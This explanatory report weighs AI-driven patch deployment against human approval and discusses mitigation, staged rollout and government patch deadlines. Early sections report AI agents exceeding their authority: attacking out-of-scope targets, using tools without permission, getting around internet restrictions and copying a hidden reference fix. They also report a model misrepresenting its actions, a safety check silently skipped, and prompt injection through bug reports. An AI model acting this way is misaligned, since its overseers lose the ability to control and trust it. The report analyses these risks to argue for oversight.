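Software that installs patches needs administrator rights on the machines it serves, so an attacker who takes it over can usually run anything on all of them. This is true whether the software follows a fixed rule or uses AI. An AI agent gives attackers another way in because it reads text written by strangers. A bug report, a public notice or a comment in source code can contain instructions addressed to the agent, and language models sometimes follow instructions in text they should only examine. An attacker could therefore take control of the agent without stealing a password. *Red Teaming Program Repair Agents* (2025) treats AI-written patches that pass their tests but hide a vulnerability as a real-world threat.

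An attacker can also fool a fixed rule, for example by disguising a malicious release as a security fix, but the rule will do no more than install that release. A misdirected agent can do whatever its permissions allow. People often grant an agent too many permissions because it keeps failing at legitimate work when it has too few. In an early version of their experiment, Le and colleagues gave an agent full administrator rights to avoid errors while it built and tested programs. Although nobody had attacked or misled it, the agent looked through a folder that contained the developers' own fix and then submitted an identical one.

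Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. Claude Code tried to send each command to a second model for a safety check, but Le and colleagues had not set up a connection to that model. Claude Code waited about two minutes for each reply, then ran the command anyway. The researchers noticed only because their experiments were taking so long. In a patching service, a similar fault could leave an agent working for weeks without a check that its owners believed was in place.

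### Agents that exceeded their authority

An agent may also overstep without an attacker's help. In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, reported results for a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model attacked simulated targets outside its assigned scope in 29.2% of runs without being asked to, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

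At about the same time, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In a Wall Street Journal interview cited in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model misrepresented its actions to users more often than earlier versions had, and also acted and used external tools without asking permission. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites the New York Times for the same decision. Such behaviour had already harmed real organisations. During a test earlier in the summer, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

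The British figure does not estimate how often a patching agent would misbehave, because the institute tested Astra with OpenAI's cyber-security filters switched off, and most customers would have them on. A service that only schedules vendors' updates also does not need tools that attack other systems. However, a service that writes fixes must run exploits to check them, so it may need looser filters than an ordinary customer, and it would have access to real machines.

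The evidence on GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to everyday use, because OpenAI had planned to offer the model in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool. It is also evidence that a developer's own tests can catch the problem before customers encounter it. In late September, OpenAI had still not resumed training its most advanced models after another agent got around restrictions on its internet access.

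OpenAI has since added monitoring that is meant to flag unusual behaviour within 15 minutes. That would be quick enough to limit many incidents, but an agent installing a bad update on 500 computers an hour could reach 125 of them before anyone was warned.

### Who answers for an outage

If a patch stops the payroll, the company can question the person who approved it or wrote the rule that let it through. If an AI agent approved the patch, responsibility could lie with the manager who gave it permission, the firm that sold it or the developer of the underlying model, and each could blame the others. A contract can specify who pays, but the company also needs to know what went wrong to prevent a repeat.

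It can be hard to establish why an AI system failed, even with expert help. Three of the seven systems in the AI Cyber Challenge final had severe stability problems. Zhang and colleagues had the source code, the competition's records and the teams' cooperation, yet for two of those systems they could identify only a likely cause, which was a project that needed about a terabyte of disk space. Team Atlanta's system did no work on one set of Java projects while still sending signals that it was running, so a company relying on those signals would have thought its patching was going well.

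The agent may also misreport its actions, as GPT-6.1 Astra did, so the company needs records that the agent cannot alter and someone to read them.

Letting an AI system decide may appeal to managers partly because it blurs responsibility. The Federal News Network commentary blamed slow approvals on officers who feared for their careers, and an AI system would relieve them of that fear. But the fear also gives officers a reason to check whether a patch will shut down a benefits office on payment day.

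A company can keep somebody responsible by naming one person who sets the agent's limits, reads its records and can switch it off. SecurityWeek's *Is Patching Dead?*, by Danelle Au, a marketing executive at the security company Cylake, quotes Wendi Whitmore of Palo Alto Networks on a related question. Whitmore wants boards to know how fast their company has committed to patch a dangerous flaw and "who has the authority to invoke it without escalation". It would be sensible for boards to ask who can stop a patch as well.

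### Whether staff can still step in

The person with the switch must also know when to use it. Suppose a team decides on 240 patches a year, or about five a week. If an AI system takes over 99% of those decisions, the team is left with two or three a year. Those are likely to be the hardest, and staff will have far less recent practice, since someone who joined two years ago may have handled only five.

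Automated deployment by rules causes some of the same loss, since nobody approves each patch there either. But people still have to write the rules and revise them when something goes wrong, which keeps them familiar with their systems. They have less reason to learn how those systems work if an AI agent adapts by itself.

None of the patching experiments described here measured this loss of skill, so its size is uncertain. Regular practice should reduce it. Au recommends exercises that time emergency approvals, and points out that a decision that takes two hours on a Tuesday afternoon might take 12 on a Sunday night. A company could extend these exercises to stopping and undoing the agent's work. It could also have staff decide one routine patch in ten before they see the agent's choice. This would slow those patches slightly, but it would give staff 24 decisions a year instead of two or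 three, and would show how often they disagreed with the agent.

### Limits, rollback and second checks

Supporters of autonomous deployment can reply that engineering could limit most of these drawbacks. Au argues for giving agents only the permissions and tools they need, and claims that a proper permission system could have contained the agent that broke into Hugging Face. This may be true, but a patching agent must be able to change important machines, so even the permissions it needs are dangerous.

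A company can still divide the work. An agent with no access to production machines could read the notices and source code and recommend a patch. Separate software could then install the patch on one group of machines at a time, provided it carried the vendor's signature. A malicious instruction in a bug report might cause a bad recommendation, but it could not make the installer run an attacker's program. This arrangement protects less well when the agent, rather than the vendor, writes the fix, because the company must then trust the agent's code.

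Rollback helps when a bad fix visibly breaks something, but not when a fix leaves the flaw open, because the program appears to work and nobody has a reason to undo the change.

Independent checks are better suited to that problem. In P2Patch, a separate program, rather than the agents themselves, judges whether the agents have succeeded by running the exploits. It also stops the repairing agent from deleting the exploits and the attacking agent from weakening the software being patched. If a test fails to run, neither agent gets credit. Whenever the attacking agent gets around the patch, the repairing agent must try again.

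Iranmanesh and colleagues tested the final patches with attacks that neither agent had seen. The second agent's work raised the average share of attacks blocked from 78.1% to 84.7%, counting only attacks that the developers' official fixes also stopped. The mean cost rose from $0.45 to $2.09 per flaw, and the median run took about 26 minutes. An automatic check this quick and inexpensive barely slows deployment, so a company has little excuse for omitting it. But 84.7% is an average over flaws, and about 22% of the individual attacks still worked.

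Team Atlanta found another inexpensive improvement, which was to have several agents each write a patch for the same flaw and another agent choose among those that passed the usual tests. The chosen patches were usually correct more often than any single agent's, and about three candidates were enough.

### How often people get it wrong

An AI system's errors should count against it only if people would make fewer. Vendors revised or withdrew 18% of the patches that Beattie and colleagues studied, and Team Atlanta found that 20% of AI agents' plausible patches were wrong. These figures are close but measure different things, because the vendors had already released their patches, while the agents' patches were first drafts.

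P2Patch allows a more direct comparison between developers' fixes and AI patches. Iranmanesh and colleagues wrote 390 attacks that worked on the original programs. The developers' official fixes stopped 324 of them. Developers have since blocked 14 of the other 66, in one case nine and a half years after the first fix. By the researchers' percentages, patches from a single AI agent stopped about 257 attacks, and patches that a second agent had tested with its own attacks stopped about 300.

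On this count, people did slightly better. The comparison is rough because the total depends on how many attacks of each sort the researchers happened to write. The researchers also used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and inexpensive model. Averaged over the flaws, GLM 5.2, a stronger model, blocked 92% of the attacks that the official fixes stopped and 80% of those they missed. It may already match the official fixes at stopping attacks.

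However, two people reviewed every patch from these AI systems that had passed the automatic checks, without knowing which model had written it. They looked for broken functions, missing safeguards and new risks, and rejected one of 99 patches from Claude Haiku 4.5 but 26 of 92 (28%) from GPT-5.6-luna. Some of those rejections may have been mistaken, but a company that deployed patches without review would not know whether its system was more like Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.6-luna.

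### What better models would change

Wrong fixes are becoming less common. Le and colleagues ran three successive Claude models on 112 old flaws. Among the patches that stopped the exploit, 43.7% of Sonnet 4.0's, 43.2% of Sonnet 4.5's and 32.7% of Opus 4.7's failed the developers' own tests. On the contest flaws, reviewers rejected 38% of the plausible patches from Claude Code with a 2025 model and about 20% of those from the best agents of early 2026. Part of the improvement may come from models having memorized published patches, which don't exist for newly discovered flaws. Shen and colleagues found that a quarter of agents' patches for well-known flaws closely resembled the developers' published ones.

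As AI-written fixes become more accurate, the delay from human review could eventually do more harm than the review prevents. At the company with an abandoned library, an AI system needs one day to write a fix and a developer needs two more to review it. Suppose the library runs on the web server from the earlier example, with a 10% chance of a successful attack within 30 days. An attack costs $1 million and a broken function costs $100,000. Suppose also that the reviewer would catch every wrong fix, that 40% of wrong fixes break a function, and that the other 60% leave the flaw fully open for the rest of the month.

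| Expected effect of skipping the review | If 20% of fixes are wrong | If 10% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by deploying two days sooner | $11,000 | $11,800 |
| Lost through broken functions | $8,000 | $4,000 |
| Lost through flaws left open | $8,900 | $4,400 |
| Overall | Loss of about $6,000 | Gain of about $3,000 |

At the error rate of early 2026, the company should keep reviewing patches before deploying them. If the rate fell below about 14%, the company should deploy first and review afterwards. The assumptions favour the reviewer, because in practice a reviewer would miss some errors.

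But the review itself can take less than two days. Zhang and colleagues report that one person took about a week to check Claude Code's patches by hand, and about a week for MultiRetrieval's, or no more than about 45 minutes per plausible patch. Those reviewers knew the flaws well, so an ordinary developer might need longer. If the company's developer could finish within two hours of receiving the fix, skipping the review would save less than $700 in expected attack losses. Skipping it would be worthwhile only if AI-written fixes were wrong less than 1% of the time.

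The other drawbacks do not shrink in the same way as models improve. A more capable model may be better at ignoring instructions hidden in a bug report, but an attacker who does take control of it gains a more capable tool with the same privileges. Newer models also do not reliably stay within their authority. GPT-6 Astra went outside its scope more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra even though it had improved in other respects. Developers can train models to behave better, and OpenAI plans to train GPT-6.1 Astra further, but this takes separate work because skill at writing patches does not make a model behave better.

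Improving the models also doesn't settle who is responsible for an outage, and it makes it harder for staff to keep their skills. If a team has 240 patches to decide on each year and its agent needs help with one in a hundred, staff still get two or three cases a year to practice on. At one in a thousand, they get one about every four years.

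## Gaining time while people keep the decision

Staff who approve every patch keep their skills, but their organisation may wait days for each decision. Organisations can save time in several ways besides removing approval, and most of these still leave an important decision to a person. The argument that faster exploits require removing approval leaves out these options.

### Mitigation first

A mitigation is usually quicker to apply than a patch because it changes less. If a website has a flaw in its image-upload page, staff can turn off uploads, restrict the page to the office network, or filter out requests that resemble the exploit. Customers may be unable to upload images for a few days, but staff don't have to rush to test a new version of the whole program. They remove the mitigation once they have tested and installed the patch.

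Itai Goldman of the security company Miggo argued in SC Media that companies should distinguish "unpatched and exposed" from "unpatched and mitigated". In his example, two companies have the same time-to-patch of four days, but one blocks the attack within four hours while the other leaves its system open. Goldman wants companies to record separately how long attackers could have got in. That period would end only when staff had tested the mitigation against the known exploit and variations of it, and checked that ordinary use still worked.

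The web server in the earlier example had a 10% chance of a successful attack within 30 days. Suppose its patch takes four days to install, including two for approval, and that a filter added after four hours stops 80% of attacks.

| What the company does | Chance of a successful attack before the patch is installed |
|---|---|
| Keeps approval, no mitigation | 3.1% |
| Drops approval, no mitigation | 2.1% |
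| Keeps approval, mitigates after four hours | 1.0% |
| Drops approval, mitigates after four hours | 0.8% |

Mitigation reduces the risk by twice as much as dropping approval does, and it also weakens the case for dropping approval. Dropping approval adds $2,000 in losses from bad updates. It saves about $10,000 in expected attack losses without the filter, but only about $2,100 with it, barely enough to cover the losses from bad updates.

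If the filter stopped only half of the attacks, dropping approval would save about $5,300 and be worthwhile again. That rate is realistic, since endpoint security software blocked about 53% of attacks in 1.8 million simulations by the testing company SafeBreach, according to SecurityWeek.

### Mitigating React2Shell

React2Shell, a flaw in the web-building toolkit React, let a stranger run code on a server with a single request. Before the flaw was disclosed on 3 December 2025, the hosting company Vercel warned Amazon, Google, Cloudflare and others, so they had mitigations ready that day. Vercel's *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell* describes what happened next.

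Vercel offered $50,000 for each new way past its filter, and 116 researchers found 20. For each one, staff reproduced the attack, turned it into a test, changed the filter and deployed the change worldwide. They made 20 updates in 48 hours, cutting their average response time from two hours to 30 minutes. Vercel also changed the software that runs its customers' sites to block the operation the exploit depended on. This second barrier works without having to recognise malicious requests and now covers 96% of the company's traffic. Vercel concluded from its logs that the filter had been highly effective, but didn't say how many attacks got past it.

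Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* reports that 582 million requests matched the company's filters in under nine days, though many were only scans for vulnerable servers. Cloudflare had to add rules for exploits that bypassed its first ones, and both companies still told customers to patch.

Customers of these companies had time to decide about the patch because someone else had decided to apply the mitigation. JPCERT/CC's *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), from Japan's computer emergency team, describes a server without that protection. On the afternoon of 5 December an attacker installed cryptocurrency-mining software. Several other attackers followed, and someone defaced the website with a warning in four languages to install the patch. The owner found out only on the evening of 7 December, after a user reported the defacement.

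Patching the server at noon on 6 December would not have removed a backdoor installed that morning. An organisation that was exposed for any length of time therefore has to look for intruders as well as patch. CISA now requires US agencies to do this in certain cases.

Tools that look for old software versions can't distinguish exposed servers from protected ones. *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025), a site by the vulnerability's discoverer, warned that scanners were reporting many servers as vulnerable although their hosts had already blocked the exploit. A manager who relied on such a scan might rush patches onto servers that could safely wait for approval.

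### Filters written by AI

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REFN*, trained a small language model to write filters for newly disclosed flaws. AI agents first collect a description of the flaw, details of the network protocol, and recordings of both attacks and ordinary traffic. The model then proposes a filter, and the system runs the recordings through it. If p is the share of blocked messages that belonged to an attack, and c is the share of the attack's messages that the filter blocked, the model's score is

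2pc / (p + c).

A filter that blocks everything has a perfect c but a low p, so it scores badly. Training rewards the model for filters that score well. Another agent makes small corrections, such as changing a port number, to filters that almost work.

In tests on 22 families of known exploits, the filters missed 7.1% of malicious traffic and blocked 0.3% of legitimate traffic. Filters were running after 3.65 hours on average and 5.3 hours at most. Ten security specialists who wrote filters by hand took more than three days on average.

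Yu and colleagues also claim 21.1% higher accuracy than the alternatives, but this compares REFN's 99.2% with a method that scored 81.9%. Another method in the same test scored 92.5% without stopping any attacks, because most of the traffic was harmless, so the share of attacks missed is a better measure than accuracy.

REFN may do worse against a new flaw. The researchers tested it on the same families of exploits they had used for training, some dating back to 2008. It also needs recordings of an attack, which may not exist on the first day. When its filters failed, the causes included missing background information (44%), missing recordings (25%) and encrypted traffic (19%). At REFN's average speed, a filter would arrive almost three hours after an exploit as fast as the 51-minute one for Drupal. Staff can turn off a feature sooner because they don't need to know what the exploit looks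 like.

REFN installs its filters without anyone's approval. A person could spend ten minutes reviewing each one without adding much to the 3.65 hours. Still, a filter is safer to install without approval than a patch, because staff can remove it quickly and it leaves the program unchanged. Errors would matter to a busy shop, though. If REFN's error rate held at a site with a million legitimate requests a day, the filter would block 3,000 of them.

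### Approval given in advance

An organisation can also approve a class of patches before any of them exists. For example, its managers might agree that every signed security update for their web-server software goes onto the internet-facing servers as soon as it passes the organisation's tests. They would also name who can suspend the rule and set an expiry date. This removes the whole approval delay for those patches, but only if the organisation has good tests and knows which servers the rule covers.

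A company can use a public list or score to decide which patches are urgent. In VentureBeat, the engineer Nik Kale recommends patching within hours if a flaw is in KEV, CISA's catalogue of known exploited flaws, and within a day if its score is at least 0.088 on EPSS, a public system that predicts exploitation. He recommends patching other severe flaws on the company's normal schedule. He cites a study of 28,377 flaws in which this method covered 85.6% of the exploited ones and cut urgent work by about 95%. It still missed about one exploited flaw in seven, so staff need to be able to mark other patches as urgent.

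With advance approval, people judge the rule instead of each patch. Nobody considers whether this month's update removes a feature that the ordering system needs, so the company depends on a test to catch the problem. People still make the real decision only if, before renewing the rule each year, they check which patches it let through and what those patches broke.

The rule can also improve the remaining approvals. If it covers 200 of a team's 240 patches a year, the team can spend six times as long on each of the other 40.

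### Staged rollout and the power to stop it

A trial group has to be large enough to reveal a fault. If an update crashes 2% of machines at random, a trial on ten machines has an 18% chance of producing a crash. The chance rises to 64% with 50 machines and 98% with 200. A small business can't run a trial that large, so it depends on its vendor to release updates in stages.

Even a large trial group protects the other machines only if somebody can stop the rollout in time. In the Autopatch example, a delay in pausing the rollout let a faulty update spread from 1,000 computers to 5,000. If staff need an hour to notice a fault and stop the rollout, but the update reaches every machine in 30 minutes, the person with authority to stop it can't do so in time. The company can avoid this by making each stage last longer than its staff need to react.

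Cloudflare caused an outage on 5 December while mitigating React2Shell (Cloudflare, 2025). Its engineers were gradually releasing a change to their filter when they found that an internal testing tool couldn't handle it. They turned the tool off through a different system, which sends settings to every server within seconds. This triggered an old programming error, and websites that accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic began returning error messages.

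The faulty setting reached the whole network within about a minute, and automatic alerts came two minutes later. By then the engineers could only undo the change, and the outage lasted about 25 minutes. A mitigation therefore needs a staged rollout too, even though staff are in a hurry to apply it.

Software can halt a rollout faster than a person can, but only for problems that somebody thought to measure. For example, a limit on crashes won't stop an update that charges customers the wrong price. People still effectively make the decision if they choose the limits and review the results between stages.

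Rollback may not work if the update has converted a database to a new format, or if the machines no longer start, as happened with CrowdStrike's update. Rolling back a security patch also reopens the flaw, so the company should keep its mitigation until the patch has run for a while without trouble.

### Patching without a restart

Hotpatching shortens a different part of the delay, the wait for a restart. Companies typically give Windows users three to five days to restart after an update, and the fix doesn't protect the computer until they do. A hotpatch changes the running program, so the fix works immediately. Tulip reports that four companies with 30,000 to 70,000 computers each patched 90% of them in half the time, without changing their policies. Microsoft chose the examples, but removing a wait of several days could easily have this effect.

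Microsoft can't deliver every fix without a restart. Its *Update schedules* lists four planned restarts and eight hotpatches a year. In 2026, June also needed a restart, according to Microsoft's *MC1323247* (2026). So did September, because some of that month's fixes changed components that can't be updated while Windows is running. Microsoft's *MC1462918* (2026) announced the September restart and gave November as the expected month for the next hotpatch. That left only two of the six monthly updates from May to October due to install without a restart.

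Hotpatching installs updates without a restart and doesn't change who approves them. But when updates require a restart, users restart on different days, so a faulty update doesn't affect them all at once. Hotpatching removes this accidental protection, so a company that adopts it should take more care to release updates in stages.

### Fewer systems that need a fast patch

Connecting fewer systems to the internet, as Ollie Whitehouse wants, also reduces the number of urgent patches. A company could start by taking its internal administration pages off the public internet. In the earlier web server example, a three-day approval was worth keeping once the 30-day chance of attack fell below about 2%. Restricting access can bring many systems below that level.

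To do this, the company must know what it has exposed, including forgotten test servers. People can then decide without a deadline which systems the public needs to reach. They can't hide an online shop, however, and the equipment that hides other systems can be vulnerable too. Cloudflare saw attackers use React2Shell to probe VPN appliances, which employees use to connect to a company's network from outside.

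### AI that prepares the decision

An approver often spends more time gathering information than judging it. AI can find out which servers use the affected component, install the patch on a copy of the system and report what breaks. Vercel found AI models particularly useful for turning researchers' reports into tests, because the attacks depended on details that people easily miss. Its AI agent also prepared upgrades as proposed changes for customers to accept. In VentureBeat, Kale recommends keeping a person "as an approver, but not as the trigger", so that preparation starts as soon as someone publishes the flaw.

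If the evidence is ready in an hour and the approver needs 15 minutes to read it, approval adds 15 minutes. Staff stay in practice because they still decide every case.

The people approving patches may accept whatever the AI system recommends. Its summary may leave out a failed test, or an attacker may have influenced the summary through text in a bug report. Approvers should therefore see the test results directly, produced by software the AI system can't alter. A manager could also occasionally include a patch with a known fault, on a test system, to find out whether anyone rejects it. If nobody ever does, the approval is probably a formality.

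### One critical flaw, hour by hour

Suppose a company runs an online shop on 200 web servers, and a vendor fixes a critical flaw in the software that handles uploaded images. The vendor announced the release time a week earlier, as Drupal did, so an engineer with authority to turn features off is on duty. The times in this example are invented.

| Time | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
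| 14:00 | The vendor publishes the patch. Software finds the 200 affected servers and alerts the engineer. | A rule |
| 14:05 | The engineer turns off image uploads on four servers, checks that customers can still order, and turns them off on the rest by 14:15. | The engineer |
| 14:15 | An AI agent begins testing the patch on a copy of the shop. | A rule |
| 14:50 | Attackers have a working exploit. | |
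| 15:00 | Staff test the mitigation with an exploit and find another way to reach the flaw. They block it by 15:30. | The engineer |
| 16:00 | The test results are ready. The engineer and the shop's manager take 15 minutes to approve a trial on four servers. | Both |
| 18:15 | After two hours without problems, they take ten minutes to approve the next 40 servers. The rollout will halt by itself if more than 1% of orders fail. | Both, then a rule |
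| 20:25 | The remaining 156 servers begin updating in stages, under the same limit. | A rule approved at 18:15 |
| 23:00 | All 200 servers have the patch. Staff search the logs for intruders before they turn uploads back on. | The engineer |

The two approvals take 25 minutes out of nine hours. Software that ran the same tests and trials without the approvals would finish at 22:35, and the servers already have the mitigation in place during those 25 minutes. To install the patch everywhere before attackers had an exploit, the company would have had to update 200 servers within 50 minutes, with no trial and little testing. If the patch had then broken the checkout, the whole shop would have closed.

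The company is still at some risk because attackers could have used the other route between 14:50 and 15:30, so staff search the logs. The half-hour repair also assumes a practised team, since Vercel's early fixes took two hours each. However, the company reaches its trial group in a little over two hours, well within Kale's four-hour target.

The plan would fail if the patch came out at 2 a.m. on a Sunday and nobody answered the alert. The company could have software turn off uploads if the engineer hasn't responded within ten minutes. Customers would lose a minor feature for one night, and people could still decide about the patch in the morning. Turning off uploads is the most urgent step and one of the easiest to undo, so it is the best one to automate.

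### Cases these methods don't cover

Some flaws can't be avoided by turning off a feature. PHP2Shell was in PHP itself, so a site owner without a reliable filter could only patch quickly or, like the Metropolitan Police, take the site offline. A shop that earns all its money online might reasonably install such a patch within the hour and accept the risk that the patch is faulty. If the flaw is in the firewall that applies the filters, the company may have nothing in front of the firewall to block the attack.

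Zero-days are even harder to defend against because staff can't filter for a flaw they don't know exists, although exposing fewer systems will protect some of them. These methods also don't help a forgotten server, because nobody will apply a patch or a mitigation to it.

A team can also run out of time. If each critical flaw takes six hours of an engineer's time, 20 flaws in one week would take 120 hours, and two engineers working normal hours have 80. They would have to use rules to approve the routine patches and save their time for the systems where a mistake would do the most damage.

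A dental practice with six computers has no engineer on duty and no test systems. It can still ask its software supplier to release updates in stages and to mitigate flaws in online services. But the dentist can't judge a patch and might take a week to notice one, so automatic installation is the better choice for those computers.

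## Government deadlines and the pressure to delegate

The dental practice can switch to automatic installation because it suits the practice. Larger organisations may drop human approval even where it is worth keeping, because a government deadline, a shortage of staff or the fear of blame leaves them little choice.

### What CISA's directive requires

CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on 10 June 2026. Civilian agencies of the US government must obey it, though it exempts national security systems and some military and intelligence systems. *BOD 26-04* (2026) bases the time an agency has to fix a flaw on four factors: whether people outside the agency can reach the machine, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether an attacker could automate every step of the attack, and whether the attacker would gain partial or total control.

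The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive gives these limits for KEV flaws on machines that face the internet.

| Can attackers automate the attack? | Control gained | Time limit | Must the agency also check for a break-in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Total | 3 days | Yes |
| Yes | Partial | 3 days | No |
| No | Total | 3 days | Yes |
| No | Partial | 14 days | No |

Flaws that attackers aren't yet using get longer limits, as do flaws on machines that the internet can't reach. Those limits run up to 60 days, and the least urgent flaws can wait for the machine's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the three-day group more broadly, as any flaw that meets at least three of the four criteria. On that reading, some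 flaws would get the three-day limit before anyone had exploited them.

Federal patching deadlines used to average two to three weeks. The new deadlines count weekends and holidays and are shorter than those of most well-run companies, according to IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026).

In exchange, agencies may postpone most of their patching. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said that at one agency only 1% of flaws would fall in the three-day group, while more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Postponing those patches would give human approvers more time for each urgent one, so the directive removes some of the pressure to replace the approvers.

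Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to “patch smarter”* (2026) reports that CISA also focused on machines at the edge of the network because, the agency said, attackers already inside mostly use stolen passwords and badly configured systems rather than product flaws. The hospital's monitoring station, where waiting ten days for approval added little risk, is the kind of machine that would get a longer deadline.

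Agencies got 180 days to prepare, so the limits apply from 7 December 2026.

### Whether a mitigation is enough

An agency can change its deadline by changing the answer to one of the four questions. For example, if it takes a server off the internet, the server is no longer exposed and the deadline is longer. Filtering out the exploit while the server stays online is probably not enough. CISA's guidance treats installing the patch as the default remedy and tells agencies that would have severe difficulty installing it to contact CISA, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026).

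The rules for cloud companies are more flexible. FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for US government use, is making its matching rules mandatory on the same day, 7 December. A provider doesn't have to fix a flaw fully if it mitigates the flaw enough that attackers can't automate the attack or can't reach the system from the internet (FedRAMP, 2026). The provider may also miss a KEV deadline for a valid technical reason.

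These rules are stricter in other ways. Providers must assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless they have evidence otherwise. This assumption would move a flaw from the last row of the table into the three-day group. FedRAMP had planned to phase the rules in between June 2027 and January 2028. It now gives providers until 7 March 2027 to comply under a corrective plan, and those that miss that deadline lose their certification.

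### Limits in India, Britain and New Zealand

The shortest limit comes from India's computer emergency team, CERT-In, which on 25 May 2026 asked organisations to contain or fix actively exploited flaws in internet-facing systems within 12 hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *India's CERT-In Sets 12-Hour Patch Deadline for Exposed Flaws* describes the figure as "indicative", and The Hacker News (2026) reports that it applies "where applicable", although headlines called it a deadline. The word "contain" suggests that a mitigation would count, so a shop that turned off image uploads in the first hour could take longer over the patch.

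In May 2026, the UK's NCSC told organisations to "update by default", with automatic updates and hotpatching where possible, and to respond immediately when attackers are exploiting a critical flaw, according to National Technology News' *NCSC urges organisations to prepare for ‘vulnerability patch wave’*. It didn't set a deadline in hours, and it accepted that some old systems can't take updates and need replacing or extra protection. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*, the advice was to start with the equipment at the edge of the network and work inwards. Safety-critical equipment is an obvious candidate for an exception to the default, because a bad update to a patient monitor or a signalling system can injure people.

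Britain's Ministry of Justice requires human approval to delay a patch rather than to install it. Staff install patches as soon as possible and shouldn't normally wait because they are worried about the patch itself. Any departure from the ministry's patching schedule needs formal approval, case by case. If an approver doesn't answer a request to wait, the patch goes in on time, instead of being held up as it would be under the usual arrangement.

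New Zealand's signals agency, the GCSB, gives government agencies two days to install critical patches on classified systems. It also requires them to have a process for evaluating or testing patches, so it evidently thinks they can do this within the deadline.

### Which limits leave time for a person

Suppose an approver works nine to five, Monday to Friday, and urgent notices arrive evenly throughout the week. Some deadlines would pass before the approver was next at work.

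| Time limit | Share of notices whose deadline passes outside working hours |
|---|---|
| 12 hours | 40% |
| 1 day | 24% |
| 2 days | 10% |
| 3 days | None |

A three-day limit always includes at least eight working hours, except over a long holiday weekend. That is plenty of time to read test results and make a decision, but a committee that meets every two weeks often couldn't wait until its next meeting to decide.

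Under a 12-hour deadline, an approver who works only office hours would often be too late. If an American company publishes a patch at 10 a.m. in Washington, it is 7:30 p.m. in Delhi, and the 12 hours run out before the office opens. Andrey Lukashenkov's complaint about time zones is therefore fair. But the online shop in the earlier example patched 200 servers in nine hours, and two human approvals took only 25 minutes of that. Human approval can therefore fit within a 12-hour deadline if the approvers are on call.

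Dropping approval wouldn't be enough to meet these limits. Of the two companies that took 30 days to install a patch, one would still need 28 days without the approval step and the other would need 10. To meet even a three-day limit, they would have to speed up testing and find maintenance windows at short notice.

CISA's guidance for the most urgent cases also gives people more to do. Within two hours of a KEV listing, an agency should decide whether it needs to look for intruders and, if so, call in a response team, Inside Privacy reports. It should collect evidence and then patch within 24 hours, and report on any break-in within 72 hours. The order matters because restarting a server erases its memory, including any traces of an attacker. An update that automatically installs and restarts the server could destroy that evidence unless software copies the memory first.

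CISA listed the PHP2Shell flaws on Monday 26 October and told federal agencies to address them by Thursday, according to *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The patches had come out on 21 October, so agencies had eight days if they started then, but only three if they waited for the listing. By the time CISA listed the flaws, attackers had been trying exploits for at least five days.

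### Complaints about the short limits

Wiley Rein calls CISA's limits "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and fears that people will mistake them for a schedule every company should follow. It also complains that the guidance doesn't deal with flaws that have no patch or that attackers use before CISA lists them. Vendors sometimes need more than three days to write a patch, and Cybersecurity Dive points out that an agency might then have to disconnect a critical system.

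Tod Beardsley, formerly of CISA, said he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could currently meet a three-day deadline. He also expects such deadlines to be frequent, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. That is hard to reconcile with Butera's 1%, but his figure comes from a single agency, and even 1% of a very large number could keep a small team busy every week.

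The warning that short deadlines encourage rushed fixes is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that they lead to more bad patches. The closest evidence suggests otherwise, since emergency changes at British financial firms caused new incidents about as often as other changes, although the FCA thought firms might have undercounted them.

There are no compliance figures for the new limits, which haven't yet come into force. The directive that created the KEV catalogue in 2021 made agencies report their progress but didn't penalise those that missed a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. Future figures may be incomplete. IANS Research says that many agencies have blocked the addresses from which CISA scans their systems, and that the accuracy of CISA's dashboard depends on the updates agencies give it. The new directive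 orders agencies to unblock the scanners and automate the reports.

None of these rules calls for removing human approval, and there is no evidence so far that any agency has removed it to meet a deadline.

### Blame for late patches

In October 2026 the FBI removed a contractor who had failed to install a patch. Intruders had stolen sensitive personal details of thousands of bureau employees, and the criminal group ShinyHunters said it had got in through Oracle's PeopleSoft software. Two people familiar with the case told Reuters that the contractor worked for Accenture (*Accenture contractor removed from FBI following damaging data breach, sources say*).

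The FBI hasn't said why the patch was late. In ITPro's *Accenture contractor removed over blunder in lead up to FBI breach*, David Neeson of the security company Barrier Networks said there may have been a good reason, such as a risk to another critical system. He said that if the contractor didn't make the decision, removing them could be a dangerous mistake and could encourage other organisations to shift responsibility too.

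Other contractors now know what a late patch can cost them. Someone who holds back a patch that would have caused an outage goes unnoticed, because the outage never happens. CISA's directive widens this difference in visibility by requiring agencies to automatically report which KEV flaws they have fixed. Their late patches will show up on a dashboard, and a bad patch that an approver stopped will look like any other delay.

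This pressure could push managers towards fixed rules or towards AI. An official afraid of approving patches too slowly might welcome a rule that someone senior has signed, or might prefer an AI system because it blurs responsibility.

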